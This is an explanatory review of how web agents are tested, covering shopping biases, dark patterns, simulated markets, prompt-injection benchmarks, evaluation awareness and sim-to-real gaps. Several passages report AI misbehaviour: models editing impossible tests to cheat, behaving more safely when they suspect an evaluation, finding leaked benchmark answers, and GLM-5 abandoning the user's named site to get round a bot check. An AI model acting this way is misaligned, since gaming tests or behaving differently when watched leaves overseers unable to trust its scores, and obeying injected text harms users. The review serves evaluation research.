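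Buecheler and colleagues also show that averages can hide a model's preference for one position. Llama-3.1-8B chose the first product about 97% of the time. Since each cue appeared first in half the trials, the model chose the product with the cue about half the time, which looks like indifference. A tester who reports results separately for each position would notice the preference.

The study includes 113,472 trials but only six pairs of products in each of two categories. Repeating a pair many times gives a precise result for that pair but little evidence about other products. Overall, the best-seller sentence offset a 12.9% price increase, but the figure for individual pairs ranged from 10% to more than 26%.

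The format of the data also affected the results. Another model tested, Jev, gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. With Jev, the value of the best-seller sentence rose from 2.0% to 10.8% when the same product descriptions were supplied as structured data instead of ordinary text. The results of two tests without a browser can therefore differ from each other as much as either differs from the result of a test on a page.

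### Pages designed to mislead

The same approach works for dark patterns, which are page designs that trick visitors into doing things they didn't intend, such as paying for a pre-ticked extra. For *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) built 600 tasks on self-hosted sites, each with and without a dark pattern. In one, the agent has to buy a bouquet and the site adds a vase to the order.

Without the dark patterns, every agent completed at least 98.7% of the tasks, and none ended up with the unwanted result. With the dark patterns, GPT-5 completed only 26.2%, and the patterns worked on it 70.8% of the time. The pages were otherwise the same, so the patterns caused the difference. People completed 81.0% of the tasks with dark patterns, and the patterns worked on them 31.0% of the time.

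Cuvin and colleagues used an agent's attempts to make the dark patterns harder to avoid, which could have biased the comparison against agents. They limited this to one round and also saved 100 real pages with dark patterns. On those pages, the patterns worked on people 33.4% of the time and on agents between 55.0% and 71.4% of the time, so the bias can't explain most of the gap. But the real pages had no pattern-free versions, so we can't tell how the agents would have done without the patterns.

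False signs of popularity worked on GPT-5 in 88.6% of attempts and on people in 17.7%, one of the largest gaps. This fits the strong response to best-seller claims in the shopping experiments.

Two related studies isolate smaller parts of a page. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) uses a sandbox called TrickyArena, where the tester can turn on dark patterns one at a time or in combination. The study measures task success separately from susceptibility because an agent can complete its task and still fall for a dark pattern, for example by buying the right bouquet but also an unwanted vase. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) gives agents the same task with either a clear or a misleading chart, and keeps the available actions and the scoring the same.

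### Simulated markets

Shoppers can also influence one another's options, and sellers can respond to shoppers. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market in which agents representing customers deal with agents representing restaurants or building contractors. The agents search, send messages, make offers and pay through a programming interface instead of web pages.

The experimenters decide what each customer wants, so these choices do have a best answer. A customer's gain from a purchase is:

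```
gain  =  value − price    if the order meets every need
gain  =  0 − price        if it misses any of them
```

The value is twice the average price of the items the customer asked for. For example, if a meal costs $10 on average, its value is $20, so a customer who gets everything they asked for at $9 gains $11. A customer who pays $9 at a restaurant without the outdoor seating they wanted loses $9.

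In one test, the search results contained three identical businesses. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the business in each position about equally often. But when businesses sent offers, agents chose the first offer 60% to 100% of the time. A test of search order alone would not have shown this. Taking the first offer does no harm if later ones are no better, so the more useful measure is how often an agent misses a better offer by not waiting.

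Longer lists of search results also led agents to make worse choices. When the number of results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The paper suggests that agents with more results contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted their early offers. This behavior wouldn't appear in a test with a single choice between two products.

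A purchase in ACES or ABxLab doesn't measure how much the customer gains. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) warns against treating a model's product choice as evidence of how much a person would benefit. An agent that favours the top row might still pick products its customer likes.

### Instructions, short tasks and new models

The shopping experiments mostly used vague instructions, and a real customer may say more. Allouah and colleagues told the agent to ignore position. For Claude Sonnet 4, this reduced the top row's advantage only slightly, from 3.5 times the bottom row's odds of being chosen to 2.8 times. When they also said that the customer was price sensitive, the advantage fell to 1.8 times, the agent's response to price more than tripled, and the "Overall Pick" tag no longer affected its choices.

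Cherep and colleagues found something similar with six models. The agents followed expert recommendations almost every time when the prompt said that the user valued experts, but the recommendations lost nearly all their effect when it said that the user distrusted experts. The large effects of tags and endorsements therefore apply to agents that have little other information to base a choice on. Customers who state clear preferences can remove much of this influence, but the influence of position is harder to remove.

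The tasks were also short. An ACES agent made one choice from one screenshot, and an ABxLab agent had at most ten actions. The short tasks kept navigation mistakes from affecting the results, but a real shopper's agent might read reviews or compare several shops before buying. Further reading could correct a first impression, though it doesn't always. In Xiao and Yu's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always opened the document that supported the right answer, but still gave the wrong answer in most of those trials.

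None of the agents spent real money. This probably matters less for an agent than for a person, because an agent never spends its own money. It would matter if the agent treated an obviously artificial shop differently from a real one, which these experiments don't test.

A bigger problem is that a model update can make the findings out of date. During Allouah and colleagues' study, Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The preview had slightly favoured the bottom row, while the release favoured the top. The share of choices going to one Fitbit watch fell by 25 percentage points, although nothing in the shop had changed. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, which had no such update, behaved almost the same in late September as in early August.

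All the models in ACES and ABxLab now have successors. Allouah and colleagues also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. ABxLab tested several, and the order of equally rated products had no clear effect on o3 and GPT-5 but did affect Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, so reasoning doesn't reliably remove the order effect.

Some of the general patterns persist in newer models. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested how these models choose between software tools with different descriptions. With a "Sponsored" label, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were 26 to 29 percentage points less likely to choose the tool with more sales talk. Order still mattered, but the GPT models favoured the first tool and Claude favoured the second. Xiao and Yu also found an order effect in Claude Opus 5 and the GPT-5.6 models, though they tested question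 answering rather than shopping.

The exact numbers are much less stable than these patterns, which makes them risky to reuse. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates a market in which AI shoppers prefer products in prominent positions, and it takes one of its position effects, 0.90, from ACES. The top-row effects that Allouah and colleagues measured ranged from 0.34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 1.22 for Claude Sonnet 4, and the Gemini figure almost doubled when they repeated the experiment less than two months later.

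## How are attacks and harmful requests tested, and do agents notice the test?

In a prompt injection attack, someone puts text in a page to make an agent follow their instructions instead of its user's. The text targets agents in particular, unlike a best-seller label, which is meant to sway anyone who visits the page. Testing this in a live shop would leave hostile text where other people's agents could read it, and a successful attack could expose a real customer's address or spend real money. In a sandbox, the tester runs the shop and invents the customer. If the agent gives away the customer's address, the address goes to another machine in the test, and the tester resets the shop afterwards.

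The tester can also play a malicious user and ask the agent to do something harmful, such as spreading false information on a forum with no readers. *DoomArena* (Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes one such test, SafeArena, which has 250 harmful tasks and 250 safe ones on four websites. It also cites evidence that testing a model in a chat isn't enough, because models that refused harmful instructions in conversation often carried them out when operating a browser.

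### Hostile text from an ordinary user

An attack test has to specify what the attacker can do. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier tests often gave the attacker too much power. For example, someone who controls a shop's checkout form doesn't need to trick an agent, because the form collects every visitor's card number anyway.

Their own test runs on isolated copies of two sites, the software platform GitLab and a forum like Reddit. The attacker is an ordinary user who can write posts, comments and bug reports, but can't change the page's layout, edit other people's comments or look inside the agent. The test includes 21 attacker goals, such as deleting the user's project or giving an outsider access to it, and the researchers checked that each one is possible on the copied sites.

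Each attack goal comes with two harmless user tasks on the same site. The tasks are easy, such as adding a thumbs-up to a problem report, so that most agents can do them when there is no attack.

### Counting successful attacks

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Testers must still decide what counts as success, and their choice can change the rate greatly.

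Evtimov and colleagues measure attack success in two ways. Agents started to follow the attacker's instructions in 22.6% to 85.7% of attempts, depending on the model, but achieved the attacker's goal in only 1.2% to 16.7%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and many of them were too weak to finish what they had started. A more capable agent that was equally easy to fool could do much more damage.

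*Harness Matters* (2026) tries to separate agents that resist an attack from agents that can't carry it out. When an attack fails, the tester looks at whether the agent can complete the matching interaction in a harmless task. The failure counts as a successful defence only if it can. Suppose 100 attempts end like this:

```
harmful action completed                         15
not completed, but the agent was capable of it   50
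not completed, and the agent wasn't capable      35

attack success, all attempts        15 / 100  =  15%
attack success, capable agent only  15 / 65   ≈  23%
```

The 15% measures the danger from this agent today, while the 23% better indicates what might happen if the agent became more skilled but no more careful.

An agent's lack of skill can also make an attack look more successful than it was. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) tested GPT-4o against attacks meant to make it abandon its task. One attack appeared to work, but GPT-4o couldn't complete any of these multi-step tasks even without an attack.

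Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ANGLER*, avoid some of these problems by reading the site's data. They use nine of the resettable sites that Wu and colleagues generated from lists of rules, and run three state checks after each attempt:

| Check | Question |
|---|---|
| User | Did the agent complete the user's task? |
| Attacker | Did the agent achieve the attacker's goal, and is the change still there at the end? |
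| Recovery | Did a harmful change happen earlier and disappear before the end? |

Before each run, the software confirms that the attacker's goal hasn't already been met, so that changes left over from earlier runs don't count as successful attacks. An agent gets credit under the recovery check if, for example, it changes the delivery address on a stranger's instructions, then notices and changes it back. The check suits only some goals because some actions can't be undone, such as sending a message that the recipient has already read.

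An attack can also harm the user without achieving its own goal. Across the eight agents that Huang and colleagues tested, the share of user tasks completed fell from 61.9% without attacks to 44.4% with them.

### Adding attacks and rules to existing test sites

DoomArena is a software layer that adds attacks to existing tests. It sits between the agent and its environment and changes what the agent receives. The tester specifies which part of the environment is hostile, which attack to use and how a program should check whether the attack succeeded. The layer works with BrowserGym, so the same attack can run on several web benchmarks without anyone rebuilding their sites.

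Boisvert and colleagues report the attack success rate, task success with and without attacks, and a "stealth rate", the share of tasks in which both the attacker and the user get what they wanted. Stealthy attacks are especially worrying because the user gets the expected result and has no reason to look for a problem.

The attack success rate can mislead on its own, because an agent that refuses all work would score 0%. In one of their experiments, GPT-4o handled shopping requests from τ-bench, the set of customer-service tasks, while a second model watched for attacks and stopped the run if it detected one. This defence cut the attack success rate from 34.8% to 2.0%. But when there was no attack, it also cut the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed from 51.3% to 15.9%, presumably because of false alarms.

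*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2026) combines usefulness and safety in one score. It attaches 3,057 rules to 375 tasks on GitLab, a store-management site and a system for customer records. Many of the rules don't involve an attacker. For example, an agent may have to ask the user before deleting a customer's record, or report an error instead of inventing a missing detail.

Some rules conflict on purpose. The organisation's rules override the user's preferences, which override the instructions for the task. If the user asks for a public software project but the organisation requires new projects to be private, the agent should make it private.

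The main measure, completion under policy, is the share of tasks that an agent completes without breaking any rule. Three older open agents completed 24.3% of tasks on average, but 15.0% without breaking a rule, so they broke at least one rule in about 38% of the tasks they completed. These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, but the measure is still useful.

Completion under policy was 18.2% for tasks with one active rule and 7.1% for tasks with five or more. Small chances of breaking each rule add up, and tasks with more rules may also be harder in other ways, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that long lists of rules confuse agents.

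Most of these tests keep an attack within one site, but an agent with access to someone's email and shopping accounts can carry information between them. *From the Wild Web to the Zoo* introduces Zoo, a simulator that puts email, login services, shops, shared documents and web analytics on a single closed network. A tester could use it to check whether a hostile email leads an agent to place an order in a shop, then trace what happened through the stored data of both services. Zoo can also reset all the linked sites to an identical starting state. Its tests so far are demonstrations, so they are better evidence that such experiments are possible than of how agents behave in them.

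### Old attack rates and newer models

Published attack success rates go out of date quickly. Saban points out that the highest ones come mostly from retired models, or from the most vulnerable model in each study. To see whether they still hold, Saban rewrote attacks by hand from the descriptions in earlier papers and tried them on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. None of 140 multi-step attempts succeeded, which puts the true rate for attacks of this kind below about 2.6%. (The count leaves out attempts on a banking task whose correct answer changed during the experiment. With those included, two of 158 succeeded.)

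The result shows less about the original attacks, because several of the earlier teams used automatic methods to find effective wording and never released that wording. The handwritten versions may therefore be much weaker. Saban also ran a simple automatic attacker, which failed in all 100 attempts, but it had only five tries at each combination of task and attack.

A model that resists attacks in a browser may still be vulnerable elsewhere. When the same two models worked as coding agents, handwritten attacks in their instruction files succeeded 33.3% of the time on average against Sonnet 4.6 and 66.8% against GPT-5.4. The most effective method worked on Sonnet 4.6 in all 40 attempts.

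The attack success rate depends on whether the attacker adapts, as well as on the agent. Huang and colleagues compared an attacker that used its earlier results to choose its next attempt with one that didn't. With the same number of attempts, the average success rate was 20.4% for the attacker that learned and 15.2% for the one that didn't. Testing with a fixed set of attacks can therefore make an agent look safer than it would be against an attacker who adapts, though here the difference was only about five percentage points.

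### Do more realistic environments reveal more unsafe behaviour?

Many testers would expect agents to notice the test, and a recent survey, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), concludes that they do. The survey classifies 40 safety tests by the realism of their environments, among other features. It places 34 in "sandboxed" settings with isolated or artificial tools, four in containers with real tools, one in an environment simulated by a language model, and one on live systems.

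They conclude, mainly from a comparison of two tests, that more realistic environments consistently produce higher rates of unsafe behaviour. In OpenAgentSafety, which gives agents real tools in containers, agents behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of the tasks that gave them the opportunity. In ToolEmu, where a language model simulates the tools, the failure rate was 23.9%.

The comparison doesn't support the conclusion. The two tests have different tasks, models and definitions of failure, and they appeared about two years apart. The 23.9% is also the rate for the safest agent in ToolEmu, while the 50% to 86% covers a range of agents. Any of these differences could produce a large gap even if realism had no effect.

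Some of the survey's classifications are also doubtful. It labels only WASP as "live", but Evtimov and colleagues built WASP to run on isolated copies so that it wouldn't affect real users or the live web. If WASP were reclassified, none of the 40 tests would be live. The survey lists AgentDojo, which tests agents that use email, banking and travel tools, as containerised in one table and as a tool simulation in another.

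Li, Fung and colleagues ran the same 12 models on four tests, which removes the choice of models as a confounding factor. Two of the tests, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, measure prompt injection, and the researchers class AgentDojo as more realistic than InjecAgent. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had attack success rates of 100% on AgentDojo and 0% on InjecAgent. The tasks and attacks also differ between the two tests, so the environment may not be the cause of the gap.

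An attack success rate of exactly 100% for three leading models is also surprising, given that GPT-5.4 resisted every valid multi-step attack in Saban's browser test. Li, Fung and colleagues argue that the vulnerability is real because the models ranked similarly across AgentDojo's different settings. But a scoring program that counted failed attacks as successful, and vice versa, would also rank the models consistently. Someone should check the scoring before relying on these numbers.

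Across all four tests, the models' safety rankings agreed no better than chance. Kendall's W, which is 1 when rankings agree perfectly and near 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.10. The tests cover misuse, prompt injection and rule-breaking under pressure, so a model's rank on one shouldn't necessarily predict its rank on another.

To measure the effect of realism, a tester would have to give the same model the same task and attack in two environments, such as a working shop and a simulated one. The survey contains no such comparison.

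### Do models recognise the tests?

Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested. If an agent resists attacks better when it suspects a test, its score will overstate its safety in ordinary use. A realistic environment might change a model's behaviour by making the test harder to recognise.

Li, Chew and colleagues measured this in *WARP* (ICML 2026), using 4,608 trajectories from six leading models on four prompt-injection tests: DoomArena, WASP, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. The last two use software tools rather than full websites, so the evidence isn't only about browsing.

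When the researchers asked models to classify the purpose of a trajectory, the models labelled more than half of the trajectories on every benchmark as tests. The question may have made them suspect a test, but on three of the four benchmarks, models also mentioned this suspicion without being asked.

The share of test sessions that models label as tests is hard to interpret without the same figure for real use. If models also mistook half of all real sessions for tests, labelling more than half of test sessions correctly would show little ability to tell the two apart. In that case, suspicion could still affect how a model behaves in a test, but it would affect its behaviour in real use in a similar way.

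The best evidence that awareness of being tested matters comes from an experiment on DoomArena. Li, Chew and colleagues added a cue stating that the run was an evaluation, and the attack success rate fell by 10.9 percentage points. To check whether any extra text would have the same effect, they also tried a cue of the same length that didn't mention a test. It did not produce the drop, so the information about the test mattered.

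The overall attack success rate on DoomArena was 22.3%. If the rate was close to that when the models weren't told about the test, telling them prevented about half of the successful attacks.

Testers still can't correct their scores by adding 10.9 points, because the experiment may overstate or understate the effect of ordinary awareness. An explicit statement is probably more convincing than a vague suspicion, which would make the measured effect too large. But models that already suspected a test may have changed less when the cue confirmed it, which would make the measured effect too small.

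The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, on an open-weight model. It separated attacked trajectories from safe ones by about two standard deviations. This is weaker evidence of evaluation awareness, because the probe may have detected the attack rather than whether the model recognized a test.

### Why attacks succeeded so often in WARP

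Li, Chew and colleagues then built a system that generates attack tests on existing simulated sites. They used it to make 50 tasks on WebArena Verified, where attacks against the same six models succeeded 80.7% of the time, compared with 22.3% on DoomArena and 27.0% on WASP. The new tasks also raised less suspicion than versions the system had not rewritten for realism.

The increase of more than 50 points could come from any combination of several changes. The researchers designed the new tests to be challenging as well as realistic, the system adapts its attacks, and the tasks and sites are different. The increase therefore doesn't establish that the models behaved well on the older tests because they recognised them as tests.

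An experiment with four conditions could separate two of them:

| | Original setting | More realistic setting |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack | A | B |
| Adapted attack | C | D |

If the tasks and models were the same in every condition, subtracting A's rate from B's would show the effect of realism, and subtracting A's from C's would show the effect of the stronger attacks. The 80.7% comes from a condition like D, while the rates for DoomArena and WASP come from conditions more like A, but with different tasks, so comparing these rates can't show how much realism contributed.

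In the cue experiment, telling models about the test changed the rate by 10.9 points, roughly a fifth of the gap between WARP and either older test. Harder attacks probably explain much of the rest, though awareness of the test could have a different effect on the new tasks.

### When a model finds the answers to its test

A model that recognises a test can also score higher on ordinary tasks, especially if the test is public and the model can search the live web. Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 difficult research questions, after an improved detection system found more cases in which the model had reached an answer in an unintended way. The company discusses this problem as evaluation awareness.

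With several cooperating agents, the system flagged 11 answers. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those questions, and 8 of the 11 answers were still correct. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, which matches the loss of three correct answers out of 1,266 questions. With a single agent, the system found three more cases, which Anthropic marked wrong without rerunning them. The single-agent score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%.

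A model that works out which benchmark a question comes from can search for the benchmark's answers. It can also find a leaked answer by accident while researching the question, and a count of unintended solutions doesn't distinguish between the two. The effect on the score was tiny here, but a tester has to find the leaks to know that.

### Can a tester measure realism?

If awareness affects results, testers need a way to tell whether a test looks like real use. Models asked to rate the realism of a single trajectory are often wrong and very confident. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) compares transcripts in pairs instead. A judge model receives one transcript from a test and one from real use, and decides which looks more real. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks the test. A rate of 50%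 would mean that the judge couldn't tell tests from real use.

The study, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, covers coding agents, not web agents. An automated auditor, itself a language model, invents a situation and plays both the user and the tools. In five scenarios, the auditor gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a programming problem with an impossible test and told it not to change the test, to see whether the model would cheat to make it pass.

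Normally the auditor has to make up all the details. Kissane and colleagues gave it materials from working systems: the standing instructions that developers give a model, descriptions of its tools, and code. The realism win rate, averaged over 50 audits, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of cheating did not change significantly.

This could mean that Sonnet 4.5 cheats about equally often whether or not it suspects a test. But at 32.8%, the judge still identified the test in about two thirds of pairs, and Kissane and colleagues raise the possibility that a model changes its behaviour only when it is almost certain that nobody is testing it. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more in the realistic audits, but the uncertainty was large.

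Menon found in spring 2026 that the win rate depends partly on the order of the transcripts, because judges tend to favour whichever one they read second. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, showing the test transcript second instead of first raised its win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points. With the stronger Opus 4.5, the difference was 7 to 9 points. Sonnet 4.5 showed a similar bias on transcripts that Menon made with the real-materials method.

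A tester can reduce this bias by showing every pair in both orders and averaging the results. The bias is unlikely to explain the whole rise from 4.6% to 32.8% unless the order differed between the two sets of audits. It is more likely to distort the exact percentages, and comparisons between studies that used different judges or orders.

Averaging doesn't resolve Menon's other objection. When the same judges rated each transcript separately, every test transcript scored lower on average than every real one, so the judges should never have picked a test transcript over a real one. But when they compared the transcripts in pairs, with the order balanced, they picked the test transcript 28% to 45% of the time with Sonnet 4.5 and 4.4% to 7% with Opus 4.5.

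Some disagreement is expected, because averaging several ratings removes random errors that remain in a single comparison. But the large gap for Sonnet 4.5 suggests that seeing a second transcript makes it less certain about a test it would otherwise recognise. A working agent sees only its own situation, which is arguably closer to rating one transcript than to comparing two. Menon used only 10 test transcripts and 10 real ones, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

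Better materials also don't make an implausible scenario convincing. Kissane and colleagues tried a scenario in which a model learns that it will be shut down and has a chance to prevent it. Even with real materials, the win rate stayed near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%. Attack tests on websites probably have the same problem, since even a perfect copy of a shop won't look like ordinary use if every visit includes an obvious attempt to steal from the customer.

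Real events can also look like tests. Sonnet 4.5 judged real conversations containing harmful requests to be less realistic than real coding sessions. When Kissane and colleagues gave such requests to Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, the models mentioned in about 1% of replies that the request might be a test. Models have also mistaken the real internet for a simulation, with more serious consequences.

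## How well do sandbox results predict behaviour on real websites?

Suppose an agent completes 60% of the shopping tasks in a sandbox. A company might conclude that the agent will complete about 60% of similar tasks in real shops. It might conclude only that this agent is a better choice than one that scored 50%. Or it might look at how the agent failed and fix those faults before release. Researchers call the difference between behaviour in a sandbox and on the live web the sim-to-real gap, but these conclusions depend on different parts of it:

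| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Same score | An agent attempts matched tasks in both places, and its success rates agree within sampling error |
| Same ranking | Many agents attempt both sets of tasks, and those that do better in the sandbox also do better on real sites |
| Same reasons for failure | Someone sorts the failures from both places into the same categories, and the shares are similar |

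Sandbox results can predict one aspect of an agent's performance on real websites without predicting others. If real sites blocked every agent on a third of the tasks, all the scores would fall, but the ranking could stay the same. An agent could also get the same score in both places but fail for different reasons, losing 20 points to CAPTCHAs on real sites and 20 to broken buttons in the sandbox.

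Robotics researchers have the same problem and have collected more evidence on how well simulated results predict real ones. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes RoboWorld, a simulator whose scores for eight robot-control systems correlate at 0.989 with their results on real robots. Another simulator captured robots' relative performance under different unfamiliar conditions but underestimated how often they succeeded. For web agents, one of the few direct comparisons between sandbox and real-website results is a small experiment in an appendix.

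### Seventy chores on real websites

*WebChoreArena* has 532 chores on WebArena's sites, such as adding up the comments on 40 forum posts. The researchers also wrote 70 chores for real websites and gave them to three of the same models:

| Model | Sandbox (532 tasks) | Real sites (70 tasks) | Tasks completed on real sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 5.7% | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8% | 24.3% | 17 |
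| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 31.4% | 22 |

The models ranked in the same order both times, and the researchers say the trends match closely. But with only three models, two unrelated tests would produce the same order one time in six.

Sampling error is also large with 70 tasks. For GPT-5 on real sites, the standard error is:

```
√(0.314 × 0.686 / 70)  ≈  5.5 percentage points
```

GPT-5's true success rate on tasks like these could therefore be anywhere from about 20% to 42%. It beat Gemini by only five tasks, which is weak evidence that it is better on real sites. Even if GPT-5 completed every task that Gemini did plus five more, two equally good models would have all five disagreements favour the same model one time in 16. The experiment does show that GPT-4o is far behind the other two in both the sandbox and on real sites, as most people would have expected.

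The drop in scores is clearer. GPT-5 lost 16.9 points (standard error about 6) and Gemini lost 12.5 (standard error about 5.5). Chance is unlikely to explain losses that large, though it could easily explain GPT-4o's small gain.

The cause of the drop is much harder to identify, because the two sets of tasks differ and the real chores may have been more difficult. The agents also received written tips about each site in the sandbox, such as where to find past orders, and their scores would have fallen on real sites if they had no such tips there.

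On real websites, both GPT-5 and Gemini kept about two thirds of their sandbox score. This would happen if a third of the real tasks were impossible for any agent, but it could also happen if the real tasks were harder for everyone. The researchers mention that many sites blocked agents for security reasons, but they don't give a number. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that scores differ between sandboxes and real sites, but only weak evidence that agents rank the same on both. It provides no evidence about why agents fail on real sites.

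### ClawBench as a compromise

ClawBench, by Zhang and colleagues, is partway between a sandbox and an ordinary live test. Its 153 tasks, such as ordering food or applying for a job, run on 144 real platforms, and the testers' software blocks only the final request. Logins, form checks and anti-bot systems work as they would for a customer.

The compromise limits which tasks the benchmark can include. Zhang and colleagues removed tasks with uncontrollable side effects and tasks that require a government ID or a code sent to a phone. A live score therefore measures performance only on the part of the live web that testers can use safely.

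In 1,224 runs by eight models, the browsers sent 177,687 other requests of types that can change data on a server. More than half were for advertising and tracking. Only 464 contained words such as "submit" or "checkout", and the researchers found none that had completed an irreversible action.

This is reassuring, but the method still depends on recognising the right request. In the example Zhang and colleagues publish with their software, the agent orders a Pad Thai on Uber Eats. The address pattern meant to identify the final request is a placeholder that matches no request, and they do not explain how the software would then identify the request to block. If the software missed it, using an invented customer without a working payment card would limit the damage.

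In the original tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 33.3%, and 68 of the 153 tasks were not completed by any model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 66.4% on WebArena Verified, which Zhang and colleagues cite to show how much harder their tasks are. They conclude that strong results on existing benchmarks don't transfer to everyday tasks on live sites.

That conclusion now looks too strong, because a different harness removed much of the gap. The original tests used a harness called OpenClaw. By May 2026, Zhang and colleagues had published scores for the same 153 tasks with another harness, Hermes:

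| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not tested | 61.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 25.5% |

With OpenClaw, Sonnet 4.6 scored 33 points lower on ClawBench than on WebArena Verified. With Hermes, it scored less than 10 points lower. A reader of the original paper could have attributed the whole difference to the live web, but most of it disappeared without any change to the model or the tasks. (The sites may have changed between the two sets of runs, though they are unlikely to have become that much easier.)

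GPT-5.4's original score is an especially poor measure of how hard real websites are. Its median run included four browser actions and sent no requests to any website, so at least half of its runs failed before loading a page.

A second version of ClawBench has 130 new tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score in May 2026, at 44.6% under a lenient rule that accepts a result unless something contradicts the instruction, and 24.6% under a strict rule that rejects anything ambiguous. All of these models now have successors, so the scores show roughly how large the gap is, not what current agents can do.

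### What stops agents on real sites?

To find out why agents failed, Zhang and colleagues read 26 of Sonnet 4.6's failed runs from the OpenClaw tests and labelled each with one or more causes:

| Cause | Runs |
|---|---|
| Anti-bot system | 8 |
| Stopped before the final submission | 7 |
| Stuck at login or sign-up | 5 |
| Chose the wrong version of a product | 4 |
| Repeated actions in a loop | 3 |
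| Invented a detail, such as a phone number | 2 |

Anti-bot systems and logins account for 13 of the 29 labels. Most self-hosted sites can't reveal either problem, because they have no anti-bot system and the tester's software often logs the agent in before the task begins.

The failures in *WebChoreArena* look quite different. In the sandbox, GPT-5 reached the page it needed in 73% to 83% of tasks, depending on the site. It then miscounted posts, answered before looking at every page of results, or forgot to sort a list by date. A developer who had only these results might improve the agent's memory and counting, but that wouldn't help it get past a login page.

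The two lists come from different models and tasks, so they can't show how often the same agent would fail for the same reason. Some of ClawBench's causes, such as picking the wrong product or forgetting to submit a form, could also occur in a sandbox, and some of the failed runs in WebArena-Pro ended with unsaved work.

Other failures appear only when an agent can reach more than one website. In one ClawBench task, the agent GLM-5 had to apply for a flat in Toronto through Zillow, a property site. Zillow required it to press and hold a button to prove that it was human. GLM-5 recognised this as a bot check, tried several ways around it, and then moved to a rental site without one, but never applied for a flat. A sandbox with a single property site and no bot check could not have shown that the agent would abandon the site its user had named.

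Sandboxes can also have obstacles that real sites don't. *WebChoreArena* describes an attempt to test OpenAI's Operator agent that failed because the WebArena sites couldn't establish a secure connection.

### Adding the obstacles one at a time

A tester can find out which features missing from a sandbox matter by adding them one at a time. *StressWeb* (2026) takes this approach, using controllable web environments and structured disturbances that imitate the variability of real sites.

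In the stapler shop, for example, such a test might find that the newsletter offer lowers an agent's success rate by 20 points.

This doesn't yet show how much the offer contributes to the sim-to-real gap, which also depends on how common such offers are:

```
points lost on real sites  ≈  share of visits with the obstacle
                              × points lost when it appears

newsletter offer              0.30 × 20  =   6
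bot check                     0.20 × 80  =  16
```

These numbers are invented, but they show why both parts matter. A sandbox can measure how many points an agent loses when an obstacle appears, but measuring how often the obstacle appears requires the live web. The sum is approximate because obstacles can interact. For example, on a slow page, a pop-up may appear only after the agent has taken its snapshot.

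WebForge's AI-built sites already include nuisances of this kind. They also use real text and pictures, and their layouts follow those of real sites in the same field. Yuan and colleagues argue that these features make the sites closer to the real web than the "sterile" ones in WebArena.

These are good reasons to expect a smaller gap, but measuring it would require running the same agents on matched tasks on real sites. WebForge also encrypts the answers to stop agents from cheating and checks each task in a browser to confirm that it is possible. Both steps make the test fairer, but they don't show that it includes what makes real sites difficult.

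WebForge claims to rank models much as other benchmarks do. That would be useful evidence of transfer to real websites if the other benchmarks use live sites, but two sandboxes might agree only because both leave out the same things.

### Live scores are uncertain too

Live tests have plenty of faults beyond the fact that pages change, so their scores shouldn't be treated as the true values that sandbox scores estimate. *Emergence WebVoyager* audited WebVoyager, a widely used set of tasks on live sites, and found 11 shortcomings. If two teams run such a benchmark under different rules, their scores may differ even when their agents are equally good.

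Online-Mind2Web, which Xue and colleagues released in 2025, was an earlier attempt at a better live test, with 300 tasks on 136 popular sites. Unlike ClawBench, it leaves out sites with strong bot protection, so an agent that struggles with bot checks could do well on Online-Mind2Web and badly on ClawBench. Both scores would be right, because the benchmarks cover different parts of the web. Princeton researchers maintained a leaderboard for the benchmark, *Online Mind2Web*, but they have stopped adding new models while they work on measuring reliability, so the leaderboard is now mainly of historical interest.

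Checking the result is also harder on live sites, because the tester can't read the site's database. In the original ClawBench tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as the judge, and Zhang and colleagues compared its verdicts with a person's for two of the agents:

| Agent | Passed by the judge | Passed by the person | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51 of 153 | 53 of 153 | 143 of 153 |
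| GPT-5.4 | 10 of 153 | 13 of 153 | 130 of 153 |

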